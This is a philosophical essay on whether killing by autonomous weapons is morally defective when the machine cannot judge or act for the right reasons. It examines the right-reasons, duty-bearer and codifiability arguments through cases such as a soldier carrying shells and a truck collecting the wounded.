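# Moral judgment and right reasons in killing by autonomous weapons

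## What is being asked when a machine selects whom to kill

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have argued for about two decades over whether armed forces may use such weapons against people. Much of the argument is about whether a machine can tell a fighter from a civilian, and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person by mistake. A narrower dispute concerns killings in which the machine makes no mistake. People disagree over whether killing in war requires an agent who understands the moral situation and acts for the right reasons, and whether a machine could be such an agent or could acceptably kill without being one.

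In one such killing, an enemy soldier is carrying shells up a hillside to a gun that is bombarding a town. No civilian is within several kilometres of him, he is unhurt, and he has given no sign of wanting to surrender. An hour earlier, a commander activated an autonomous weapon and set it to attack enemy troops in that valley. Its sensors detect him, its software matches him to a target profile, and it fires. He dies at once, and nobody else is harmed.

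The law of war would have allowed a conscientious soldier in the weapon's place to shoot the man. She would have watched him through her sight, seen what he was carrying and where he was taking it, thought of the people in the town, perhaps hesitated because he looked about nineteen, and fired. Some philosophers hold that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they kill lawfully, so we will also assume that her cause is just and that her shot would have been morally permissible, meaning not wrong. Whether the soldier or the weapon fires, the man dies and the town is equally safe. But the soldier would have had some understanding of why she was permitted to kill him, while the weapon, as far as anyone can tell, had none. Is anything morally missing from the weapon's killing, and if so, does that make the killing wrong?

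The case leaves out nearly everything that makes these weapons frightening in practice, so an objection that still holds here does not depend on poor sensors or careless commanders. The case is also close to what diplomats are debating. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a ban would cover the weapon on the hillside. Governments have agreed to much less. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, gave themselves two years to work out an instrument, without settling its legal force. Their experts had affirmed in September that complying with international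 law requires human control and judgment, but they had also cut a reference to ethical considerations from the text, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". The change seems to matter little, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the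 lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon meets this definition even if a human has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026, when the group was about to adopt its final version, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a UN transcript of the session.

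Definitions this wide cover very different machines. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) describes a range that runs from the antipersonnel mine, which "decides" to explode when its pressure sensor registers a footstep, to human beings and, in theory, artificial minds with human capacities. The interesting weapons are between these extremes. Sparrow observes that anyone who pictures autonomous weapons as elaborate mines will wonder why they cause concern, while anyone who reserves "autonomous" for machines with human capacities will think there is nothing to worry about yet.

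Where the middle begins is a matter of choice. Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun in service since 1980, runs from search to kill assessment with no operator input, so it fits the broader American definition. Sparrow classes it as merely automatic and sets it aside. He calls a weapon autonomous only if it is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what it will attack and why. He thinks people will struggle to explain what such a weapon did without talking of its "reasons". The broader definition is better here because it leaves open whether such talk is ever literally true. Sparrow's definition is still useful because it helps explain why people don't ask about the motives of a simple weapon such as a landmine.

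It is hard to establish how many weapons now select human targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar emitters, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, but it attacks equipment. The clearest recent report is about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that stays in the air until it finds something to strike). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as in use from February 2025 and reportedly able to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. The description of the V2U as autonomous comes from the intelligence service of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In some of the best-known drone operations, people still chose the targets. During Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and onboard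 software kept the drones on course when the signal dropped.

News reports over the year differed on how autonomous the weapons in use were. In March 2026, bdnews24 (2026) carried a Reuters report of AI-assisted "semi-autonomous" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In September, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already using weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* were more cautious in November, saying that armed drones that strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. The Pentagon denies that its own AI selects or strikes targets autonomously, but the targeting doctrine it revised in April allows that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", as NDTV's *Pentagon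 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* disclosed. The weapon in the opening case is therefore probably not science fiction, but these reports establish very little about what any such weapon did in a particular strike.

### Acts, reasons and rules

Judging an act is different from judging the person who does it. A man who pulls a child out of a river because he hopes for a reward has done the right thing, but he deserves little credit for it. Philosophers call that credit moral worth. An agent earns it by doing what is right for the reasons that make it right. Permissibility, by contrast, is a judgment about the act. Someone could therefore accept that the weapon on the hillside has no moral worth and still deny that anything wrong happened there.

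The river case also separates two senses of "reason". The child's danger justifies the rescue, while the hope of a reward is what philosophers call the rescuer's motivating reason, the consideration for which he acts. In decent people the two usually coincide. But a second soldier on the hillside might shoot the same man out of hatred for his nation, without thinking of the shells or the town. The justification for killing him would be just as good, but she would not be acting on it. The weapon is a stranger case, since it may have no motivating reason at all.

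Objections also differ in strength. A pro tanto reason always counts but can be outweighed. A promise to meet a friend, for example, still counts when a stranger needs driving to hospital, but the stranger's need outweighs it. If the absence of right reasons is a pro tanto objection to autonomous weapons, saving enough civilian lives could outweigh it, and the dispute is then about how many are enough. If the objection is decisive, it cannot be outweighed, however many lives the weapons would save. Writers who agree that something is missing when an autonomous weapon kills can therefore disagree completely about what armies should do.

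Many of these disagreements stem from an older one about what makes acts right. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome compared with the alternatives. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the better outcome; the standard example is the surgeon who kills one healthy patient to save five with his organs. In the literature, consequentialists tend to favour autonomous weapons and deontologists tend to oppose them, but neither theory requires this. A consequentialist may fear that cheap, tireless weapons will make wars more frequent. A deontologist may think that a combatant who is helping to shell a town has lost his right not to be killed, so it is not obvious what a machine would violate by killing him.

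The law of war sets rules for the same killing. Under distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Necessity rules out force beyond what the military purpose requires. Another rule protects combatants who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Sparrow stresses that applying these rules takes a great deal of knowledge of the world. In many places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, so carrying one does not show that a man is a combatant. How many civilian deaths a commander may knowingly accept depends on what the attack is meant to gain, whether other means would do, and whether the chance is likely to come again.

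The opening case stipulates that every one of these rules has been met, and proportionality hardly matters because no civilians are near. The rules also bind the commander, not the weapon. The GGE on LAWS wrote in its draft that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The rules do not require pure motives either. A soldier who shoots a lawful target out of hatred, using no more force than she needs, has committed no war crime. Lawfulness therefore does not help answer the moral question about the hillside.

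### Three questions that run together

Both opponents and defenders of killing by machines often confuse three questions: whether the machine decides anything, whether it can make moral judgments, and whether it needs to.

Whether the machine decides anything depends partly on what "selecting" a target means, and no authoritative account exists. Sari explains that people usually define a target profile in advance and the system compares its sensor data with that profile. Humans and machine share the selection if it includes choosing the profile. If selection means only finding a match, the machine does it alone, but only because that definition excludes the human contribution. The chair of the UN experts distinguished a particular group that personnel have themselves picked out, such as one formation, from a category within which the system finds its own targets. Even that distinction can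 become hard to apply after launch. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether hunting them down one by one still carries out the commander's choice.

In the valley, the commander chose the category of target and the machine selected this man to be killed. If Sari is right that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked, some of the verification the law requires was still undone at activation. The ICRC suggests that an operator must complete the verification before launch. Whether the machine made its own decision after the commander switched it on, or merely put hers into effect, is an important philosophical question. Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his objection, that these weapons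 fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, works only if the robot itself does the killing.

It is harder to show that a machine can judge morally than that it can decide. Moral judgment is the capacity to see what matters morally in a particular case and to weigh it, beyond applying a stated rule. A mine determines who dies without judging anything. A far more capable machine might always hold fire when a man raises his hands, yet register the raised hands only as a feature that lowers a score. Whether that falls short of judgment, or is what judgment amounts to, depends both on facts about machines and on what one takes judgment to be.

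No engineering result can settle whether the machine needs to judge. A rifle needs no judgment, because the person holding it supplies all that the shot requires. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, goes further and argues that reducing human suffering matters most to justice in war, and that the properties critics find lacking in autonomous weapons, such as acting for reasons, matter at best indirectly. He may be wrong, but anyone who argues that machines must not kill because they cannot judge has assumed that he is. People just as often make the opposite mistake of inferring from a low civilian toll that the machine judged, when the toll is evidence of a good result and does not by itself show any judgment.

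### Five views

In a 2015 paper, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a killing is morally defective unless whoever decides on it acts for the considerations that justify it (here called the right-reasons requirement), and that autonomous weapons cannot meet this requirement. A separate view is that the ethics of combat is not codifiable. No finite set of rules gives the right answer in every case without further judgment, so a machine running on rules will eventually go wrong. On the outcome view, armed forces may use an autonomous weapon where it causes less wrongful harm than human soldiers would. Others place the judgment with the deployer, the person or command that decides to activate the weapon, and regard the machine as the deployer's means of killing. Still others hold that machines could become moral agents themselves, perhaps even full ethical agents, the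 highest category on the philosopher James Moor's scale. Full ethical agents make and justify moral judgments and have what most people think this requires, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will.

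## The view that killing requires an agent who acts for the right reasons

Most earlier objections to autonomous weapons concerned faults that engineers might one day fix, such as poor target recognition, and many applied equally to driverless cars. In their 2015 paper, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser try to avoid both weaknesses with two arguments. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules for a machine to follow. The second rests on the right-reasons requirement and applies even to a machine that reaches the right decision every time.

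The three authors make this second argument because machines might break the rules of war less often than people do, even without moral judgment. They distinguish three kinds of mistake that lead combatants to break those rules. A soldier makes an empirical mistake when she takes a camera for a gun, and a practical mistake when she decides correctly but is so tired that she hits a bystander. A moral mistake is a wrong answer about what to do even with all the facts in hand. The three authors accept that machines may make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on the paper, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A human soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because she is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgment does so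 only 5% of the time. With those error rates, it is hard to see why anyone would send the soldier.

The 2015 paper answers that just war theory, the tradition of thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight, asks more of combatants than hitting the right targets. It also asks them to act for the right reasons. The argument has three premises:

1. There is a serious moral objection to letting anyone decide whom to kill in war who does not act for the considerations that justify the killing, even if he kills only legitimate targets.
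2. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot act for any reasons at all, so it cannot act for the right ones.

It follows that there is a serious moral objection to deploying autonomous weapons against people.

The first premise has a long history. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, cite Augustine, who thought that soldiers themselves must act for the right reasons, and Aquinas, who quoted him with approval. But the tradition's best-known rule about reasons, the rule of right intention, governs the decision to go to war. Applying the same demand to a soldier pulling a trigger requires further support, which the 2015 paper tries to provide with imagined cases.

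### Two soldiers and a policy

Purves and his co-authors imagine a Racist Soldier who joins a just war, such as one of self-defence, because he hates the enemy's people. He kills scores of enemy soldiers without breaking any rules. They expect us to find something wrong with sending him, and they think the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons. They extend this judgment to autonomous weapons, which would not act for the right reasons either.

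Extending the argument to machines requires a second case, because machines don't hate anyone. The Sociopathic Soldier kills just as lawfully, but killing leaves him unmoved. The three authors assume that he cannot appreciate moral reasons, though they acknowledge that the evidence on psychopaths also fits the view that they recognise moral facts and don't care. If we object to sending him too, then killing without moral reasons is objectionable even when the killer isn't acting for wrong ones.

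Madock describes this soldier as having no reasons at all for what he does, which seems too strong. A sociopath who shoots a man may want his pay, or want to stay out of trouble with his sergeant, and these are motivating reasons even though they are not moral ones. The case therefore extends the argument only from bad reasons to reasons with no moral content, but the argument has to cover a machine with no reasons of any kind. Perhaps the machine is further from the ideal than the sociopath is. But the ideal may not apply to the machine at all, just as it doesn't apply to an avalanche, since nobody thinks an avalanche that buries an enemy patrol has killed in a worse way than a sociopath would have.

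A third case, Racist Policy, responds to some critics who hold that reasons matter morally when a state chooses its policies, but that a soldier's private motives are his own affair. The authors imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, with the Confederacy in the American Civil War as a hypothetical example. Because the state has endorsed the soldiers' motives, the critic can no longer set them aside as private. Autonomous weapons could also become official policy. The authors make a similar point about sociopaths. Every army lets some in by accident, but fielding large numbers of them on purpose would be morally different.

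We may be uneasy about both soldiers because of what they are likely to do next. A man who hates the enemy's people is more likely to shoot prisoners, and a man who feels nothing when he kills may harm civilians as soon as it suits him. A commander who sends either of them risks other people's lives, and that could make the decision wrong whatever the soldier's reasons for the lawful killings.

To separate the two explanations, suppose the commander knows that the sociopath will obey every rule until the war ends and then live harmlessly. Much of the unease goes away, though probably not all of it, because it is still terrible that a man can kill someone and feel nothing. But that is a judgment about the man, and it doesn't settle whether his act was permissible. The 2015 paper invites this reading by saying that its objection could be restated in terms of Julia Markovits's account of moral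 worth. The man who pulled the child from the river for a reward also did nothing of moral worth, yet it would have been absurd to stop him. Many philosophers deny that an agent's motives ever affect whether an act is permissible.

This test isn't perfect either. People find it hard to believe a story that rules out all risk, so some of the remaining unease may still be fear. The authors also explain what is wrong with the sociopath in another way, by comparing him with the utilitarian whom Bernard Williams criticised. Williams thought that a utilitarian could reach the right answer about whether to kill one person to save others, and still go wrong by treating the answer as obvious. Likewise, the sociopath finds nothing difficult in killing, when a decent soldier should find it difficult. This objection doesn't depend on any prediction about his later conduct. It applies less clearly to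 a machine, because nothing seems obvious or difficult to a machine.

The policy case transfers even less well to machines. A state that recruits racists to kill is repellent in large part because it expresses contempt for the people they kill. A state can send machines to kill without hating anyone. It may still disrespect its enemies, as Sparrow argues, but that is a separate objection, which does not depend on the machine's reasons.

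### What it takes to act for a reason

The third premise, that a machine cannot act for reasons, rests on two accounts of acting for a reason. The first, associated with Donald Davidson, holds that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it lead her to act. The soldier on the hillside wants the town to be safe and believes that shooting the man with the shells will help, so she shoots. The second account holds that someone acts for a reason when she takes some consideration to count in favour of what she does. The soldier meets this condition if she sees the shells, and where the man is taking them, as a reason to fire, even if no desire fully explains her action.

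Philosophers disagree about what it means to take something as a reason. T. M. Scanlon understands it as something like a belief about what counts as a reason. Mark Schroeder thinks the consideration strikes the agent as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it when she thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues argue that a machine does neither, because it has no desires, no beliefs and no mind in which to hold a consideration. Skerker and colleagues add that beliefs and desires probably require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to have them.

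The argument concerns quite limited machines, which make sophisticated targeting decisions but could not play good chess or pass for a human in conversation. It is easy to deny that such a machine has beliefs. The denial is more controversial for machines with broader abilities, because functionalists hold that any state that plays the role of a belief is a belief.

Madock, following a referee, objects that machines will have reasons for their decisions, though not human-like or easily discovered ones. This confuses reasons that explain an event with reasons that motivate an agent. Rust may explain why a bridge collapsed, but it was not the bridge's reason for collapsing. Engineers may likewise be able to explain that a weapon fired because a score crossed a threshold. To show that the weapon had a motivating reason, they would also need to show that it treated something as counting in favour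 of firing.

A more serious problem is that the third premise makes the second harder to believe. If the weapon wants nothing and believes nothing, it is unclear in what sense it decides whom to kill, since deciding seems to need a mind about as much as acting for a reason does. A sceptic about machine minds might therefore say that only the commander who activated the weapon decided anything, and she may have had excellent reasons. To resist this, Purves and his co-authors need a weapon that does enough that the decision is no longer hers, but that lacks whatever would let it have reasons. Perhaps there are such weapons, but the argument that they have no reasons does not show that they make decisions.

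### How much the objection weighs

The three authors claim that there is a strong pro tanto reason against using autonomous weapons to make life-or-death decisions, but they do not ask for an absolute ban. If the weapons were significantly better than human soldiers morally, for example because they made fewer mistakes, it could be right to use them. They still call the objection non-contingent, because the reason against using the weapons remains even when stronger reasons outweigh it.

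A referee asked them whether a landmine with sensors and software good enough to tell a soldier from a farmer would raise a moral problem that an ordinary mine doesn't. They concede that it would. The autonomous mine faces at least one serious pro tanto objection that the ordinary mine does not, they say, because only the autonomous mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that one must weigh this objection against the mine's benefits. Ordinary mines often kill civilians, and a mine that spared them would be morally better in that respect.

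The concession is consistent with the argument, but it is awkward. Suppose a child walks down a mined path with a soldier some way behind her. An ordinary mine would kill her, while an autonomous mine would let her pass and kill the soldier. According to the argument, the autonomous mine has a moral drawback that the ordinary one lacks, even though nobody would hesitate over which to lay. A defender can reply that the child's life is so important that we don't notice the smaller consideration on the other side. But on a path that only enemy soldiers use, the two mines would kill the same men, so nothing would hide the drawback. It is still hard to see why anyone should care which mine is under that path.

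The 2015 paper also does not say how many lives it would take to outweigh its objection. Nobody can say exactly how much a promise weighs either, but the omission limits how useful the argument is to a general. Even when machines and soldiers would do equally well, the objection does not clearly settle the choice in favour of the soldiers, because sending the machine spares them the danger. Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders must not expose their troops to lethal risks that a mission does not require, and all three authors find the corresponding argument for autonomous weapons compelling. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, also raises the preservation of human life as an argument for deploying them. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and calls the 2015 argument unsound.

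Madock tries to refute this view with an imaginary war. Nations agree in advance to settle their conflict by letting autonomous weapons fight each other in a zone without civilians, so no human being fights or dies. Madock takes it as obvious that such a war would be permissible, provided that the result does not bring a tyrant to power. But the weapons would act for no reasons, so the right-reasons view implies that the war would be wrong. He concludes that we should reject the view.

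But the 2015 objection covers machines that make life-or-death decisions. In Madock's war, machines only destroy other machines, and nobody kills anyone. Even if the objection did apply, the lives saved could outweigh it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser did not claim that it is always wrong to let a machine fight without the right reasons, which is the view that Madock's war refutes.

### The permission to attack

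Purves and Jenkins admit in their later paper with Skerker that the right-reasons argument "cuts both ways", because a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. So Skerker and colleagues look for an objection that does not depend on soldiers' actual motives.

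They start from the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill and are equally open to attack, whichever side has the just cause. They explain it by comparing soldiers with the police. We owe our neighbours some protection of their rights, and the police provide much of it. They could not do this if everyone insisted on all his rights, so we give up certain claims against officers who follow the rules. This is why an officer can arrest a suspect by due process without wronging him, and why a tourist must obey the police in a foreign country.

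Soldiers, on this account, similarly give up their claim not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who represent a basically just state and follow the rules of war. In return they gain permission to attack those enemies. Soldiers don't sign an agreement to this effect. Skerker and colleagues say only that we can model volunteers as having agreed to these terms when they took on the role of soldier, and they leave out the more complicated argument about conscripts. A soldier gives up only his claim against these enemies, not his whole right to life, since waiving that would allow anybody to kill him.

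Who can receive such a permission? Only a duty-bearer can, Skerker and colleagues argue, because it makes no sense to permit something to an entity that could never have a duty to refrain. They give ten conditions for being a duty-bearer. The first five make an agent morally responsible and the rest make her morally mature:

1. She can voluntarily do things intentionally.
2. She is physically free to act or not to act.
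3. She has a basic understanding of how her acts affect people and things.
4. She can form an intention to do something specific and carry it out.
5. She can form intentions in response to reasons.
6. She can largely control her impulses.
7. She has morally significant interests of her own.
8. She appreciates the rights and duties that bear on her interests and on other people's.
9. She can judge when her duties require her to stop pursuing her own interests.
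10. She can weigh whether to use a right when using it would affect others.

A landlord shows the last of these when she delays evicting a tenant who has fallen behind on rent because of a serious illness.

Skerker and colleagues set aside the condition about impulses, because robots have no impulses of the relevant kind. They also set aside the tenth condition, because whether a weapon has any right to kill is the question at issue. On the other conditions, they grant that a future weapon might recognise surrender, obey the law of war and behave exactly as a responsible agent would. They think it could follow moral rules but would still not understand them as moral, or be able to tell how they differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties.

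Their reason is that a machine cannot understand the value of human life. A person learns what a life is worth from her own. She knows that she will die and has felt what it is to pursue a project and fail, so she can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. A machine is further from this understanding than a sociopath, who at least values his own life, even if he cannot extend that concern to anyone else.

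Skerker and colleagues argue that an enemy soldier cannot give a machine permission to attack him, and that the officer who deploys it cannot pass on her own permission to do so. They compare her to an accountant, who may not send a client's financial records to another firm just because the client let him read them. Similarly, an executive cannot hand over his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. A gun does not raise this problem because the soldier who fires it chooses the target, as does a submarine officer who launches a missile at people he will never see. But an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon hands the choice of target to something the enemy never accepted as an attacker. Skerker and colleagues conclude that everyone such a weapon targets, including armed enemy soldiers, is an illegitimate target. In their view, a volunteer soldier has no rational grounds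 to resent a human enemy who wounds him, but he may resent an officer who sends a machine to attack him.

On this version, the killer must have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he uses it. That deals with the problem about soldiers' motives, but it changes the verdict on the earlier cases. The Racist Soldier presumably could see the value of his enemies' lives if he tried, so he has the same permission to kill them as anybody else, and the new argument cannot explain what was wrong with sending him. There is also a problem with sociopaths. Skerker and colleagues say that an army of sadistic sociopaths would wrong the soldiers it killed, because its members are not duty-bearers. It seems to follow that a single undiagnosed sociopath who kills an enemy in a lawful attack violates the dead man's rights, even though nobody on either side knew he was unusual.

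The accountant analogy is also weaker than it looks. The other firm employs people who will read the client's records. If the accountant instead ran the records through software on his own computer that finds suspicious entries without being told where to look, he would have shown them to nobody, and the client would have little reason to complain. Skerker and colleagues accept that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a person kills. They argue that a highly sophisticated one could follow the rules of war by avoiding empirical and practical mistakes, without being a moral agent, and that using it would then count as handing over the task of harming. But this shows only that a machine could behave well without being an agent, which would make it more like very good accounting software than like the other firm.

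Even if soldiers cannot give permission to a machine, perhaps they could permit enemy officers to use one, just as clients can agree to let another firm see their records. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers accept the rules of war partly because the rules spare them unnecessary suffering. If a weapon recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened recruit, a soldier who might one day want to surrender could have good reason to prefer the weapon. Skerker and colleagues would answer that he can accept attack only from someone who understands the gravity of killing. That may be true, but the model of an agreement does not explain why soldiers cannot accept terms that might benefit them.

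### If combatants are not moral equals

Philosophers known as revisionists condemn even lawful killing for an unjust cause and reject the moral equality of combatants. On a common revisionist account, contributing to an unjust threat, rather than any agreement, makes a soldier lose his right not to be killed.

The contractual objection is then weak. On our assumptions, the man on the hillside is helping to shell a town for an unjust cause. If he has thereby lost his right not to be killed, killing him violates none of his rights, whether or not the weapon understands the value of life. Suppose instead that his side had the weapon and used it to kill a soldier defending the town. Killing her would violate her rights whether a machine or a human soldier did it.

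A revisionist could still say that a man who has lost his right to life keeps some claim over who may take it. Similarly, a burglar may have lost his right to stay out of prison, but he can still complain if his neighbours lock him in a cellar. This is reasonable, but the revisionist needs a separate argument for it, because Skerker and colleagues explain why some agents and not others may kill soldiers by appealing to the agreement between combatants, which the revisionist has rejected.

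Skerker and colleagues do not defend the moral equality of combatants. They say they want to explain why so many people recoil from killing by machines, and that people who believe in the doctrine will recoil whether or not it is true. One of them, who has spent his career working with the US military, reports that service personnel overwhelmingly accept the doctrine for conventional enemies. This may explain soldiers' feelings well, but Skerker and colleagues also claim to have found a genuine moral objection, that the officer who deploys the weapon wrongs the soldiers it kills. If the doctrine is false, the officer has broken no agreement with those soldiers, and people who recoil from the weapon on that ground are mistaken.

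## The view that the ethics of combat cannot be written as rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, also argue that a machine cannot exercise the judgment needed to attack only the people it should. A machine does only what its program tells it to do, so it could judge morally only if someone could write moral judgment down as a set of rules, which they say is impossible. If they are right, a machine in combat will sooner or later kill someone whom a person of good judgment would have spared, however good its sensors are. Objections about reasons or permissions, by contrast, apply even to a weapon that attacks only the people it should.

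Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the authors defend the claim about morality at length but barely defend the claim about machines. They also take no position on what moral judgment requires instead of following rules. It might require consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think a programmed machine could have none of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that formal rules could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge.

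### Why morality might not fit a code

The best-known source for the claim about morality is John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge, though not knowledge of a theory. Like Aristotle, he thinks generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However subtle a code is, he writes, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would strike even its author as wrong.

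McDowell suspects people expect a code because they assume anyone who acts consistently must be following a formula. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him another rule for interpreting "add 2", but he could misunderstand that one too. Most of us continue the series correctly because we share similar training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again. If even arithmetic depends on this, we need not suppose that a virtuous person consults a code.

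McDowell makes a related point about hard cases, in which a person who has run out of arguments can only say "You just don't see it." *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on McDowell, explains that anyone who thinks moral reasoning is deduction from principles must hold that people in this position are not clever enough to apply the principles they already have. On that view the case is not really hard, so if some cases really are hard, moral reasoning is probably not deduction.

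The arithmetic example isn't enough to support the argument about machines. It shows that a person can be competent without following a formula, but it doesn't rule out a formula that would match what she does. There is a formula for adding 2, and calculators apply it. The evidence that morality is different comes mostly from our extensive experience of making rules and then finding exceptions to them, which doesn't prove that no formula could work.

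Jonathan Dancy offers a reason to think that the exceptions never run out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes every act of promise-breaking wrong overall, while a contributory one gives only a pro tanto reason not to break a promise. Dancy rejects even contributory principles because he thinks a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. For example, the fear an attack will cause among enemy troops usually counts in its favour, because frightened troops may run away instead of fighting. But if those troops are guarding prisoners and would panic and shoot the prisoners, their fear counts against the attack.

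A believer in principles can reply that the deaths at stake mattered, not the fear, and that they count the same way in both cases. To answer this, Dancy needs more basic features that can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure may be one. It ordinarily counts in favour of whatever produces it, but a soldier's pleasure in killing doesn't count in favour of the killing and arguably makes it worse. Even so, Hooker, a critic of Dancy, questions whether holism supports particularism, the view that morality does not depend on principles. A principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" allows for this reversal and is still a principle. Ethics would be impossible to codify only if the list of such conditions were endless, and holism alone doesn't show that it is.

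Particularists deny that any finite account can specify when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Berker (2007) argues that these two denials together leave particularists without a coherent notion of a reason. If nothing general can be said on either point, it is hard to see what we learn when someone tells us that a man's wound is a reason not to shoot him.

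Purves and colleagues don't need to rely on Dancy, however, because philosophers who believe in principles also admit that using them takes judgment. Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that rules of conduct always need exceptions because of "the complicated nature of human affairs". W. D. Ross thought that when basic duties conflict, such as keeping a promise and preventing harm, we can only study the situation until we form an opinion about which duty is weightier. Brad Hooker, who defends a rule-based form of consequentialism, writes that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and interpretation. These admissions are weaker than McDowell's claim, since a philosopher can believe that the right rules exist and still think it takes judgment to apply them. But a machine with a perfect list of rules would also have to recognise when each of them applied.

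One particularist reply helps the case against machines less than it may seem to. Someone who believes that killing is wrong can account for self-defence by amending the principle to "killing is wrong except in self-defence". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that, for the particularist, the features of the particular case still determine whether the killing is wrong, even when the amended principle gives the same verdict. That may be true, but a principle that gave the right verdict in every case would be good enough for an engineer building a weapon, even if it did not explain what made a killing wrong.

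### A truck at the gun position

Suppose the weapon stays above the valley after killing the man with the shells. Another strike has wrecked the gun, and several of its crew are lying wounded beside it. An unmarked pickup truck drives up, and two men get out and begin lifting the wounded into the back. The weapon's designers have given it a rule that it must not attack people collecting the wounded.

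This is a good rule, but armies have found reasons to qualify it. Schieman (2022) explains in *LAWS and the Law* that fighters have often used unmarked vehicles to recover valuable weapons and intelligence after an engagement. Rules of engagement in counter-insurgency campaigns have therefore often let soldiers fire on such vehicles, even ones that seemed to be giving life-saving care. The Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent so that the wounded can be helped. That reason applies just as well to an unmarked truck, but the truck does not have the same protection.

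So the designers add "unless they are also recovering weapons". One of the men then puts a wounded gunner's rifle in the truck, perhaps to use in the next fight, or perhaps to avoid leaving a loaded rifle beside a delirious man. The designers exempt personal weapons, and the men load the gun's sight, which is small, expensive and hard to replace. The designers try "unless their main purpose is to recover weapons". But a camera cannot detect a main purpose, and if the truck holds six wounded men and one gunsight, people may disagree about which purpose is the main one. Each amendment improves the rule but contains a word that someone has to interpret.

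The written law has the same problem. One article on operations at sea and in the air requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths, and Schieman notes that nearly everything it demands depends on the word "reasonable". The article is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high, but permits almost anything if it is low. Schieman has similar trouble when he tells his son not to hit people. He means something like "unless they are physically harming you", but struggles to list the exceptions precisely.

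MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. MacIntosh argues that law in its finished form is algorithmic, and that the "higher" functions behind morality and law are the easiest to automate. The hardest are perceptual skills we share with animals, such as identifying the things around us. MacIntosh compares medicine, where it is fairly easy to program a system that makes diagnoses once it has a description of the case. In the truck case, though, most of the difficulty is in the description. Once we agree whether the men are rescuing the wounded or salvaging the gun, the verdict is easy. MacIntosh may be right that machines could reach that verdict. McDowell could accept this, because he thinks seeing the situation correctly is a large part of being virtuous.

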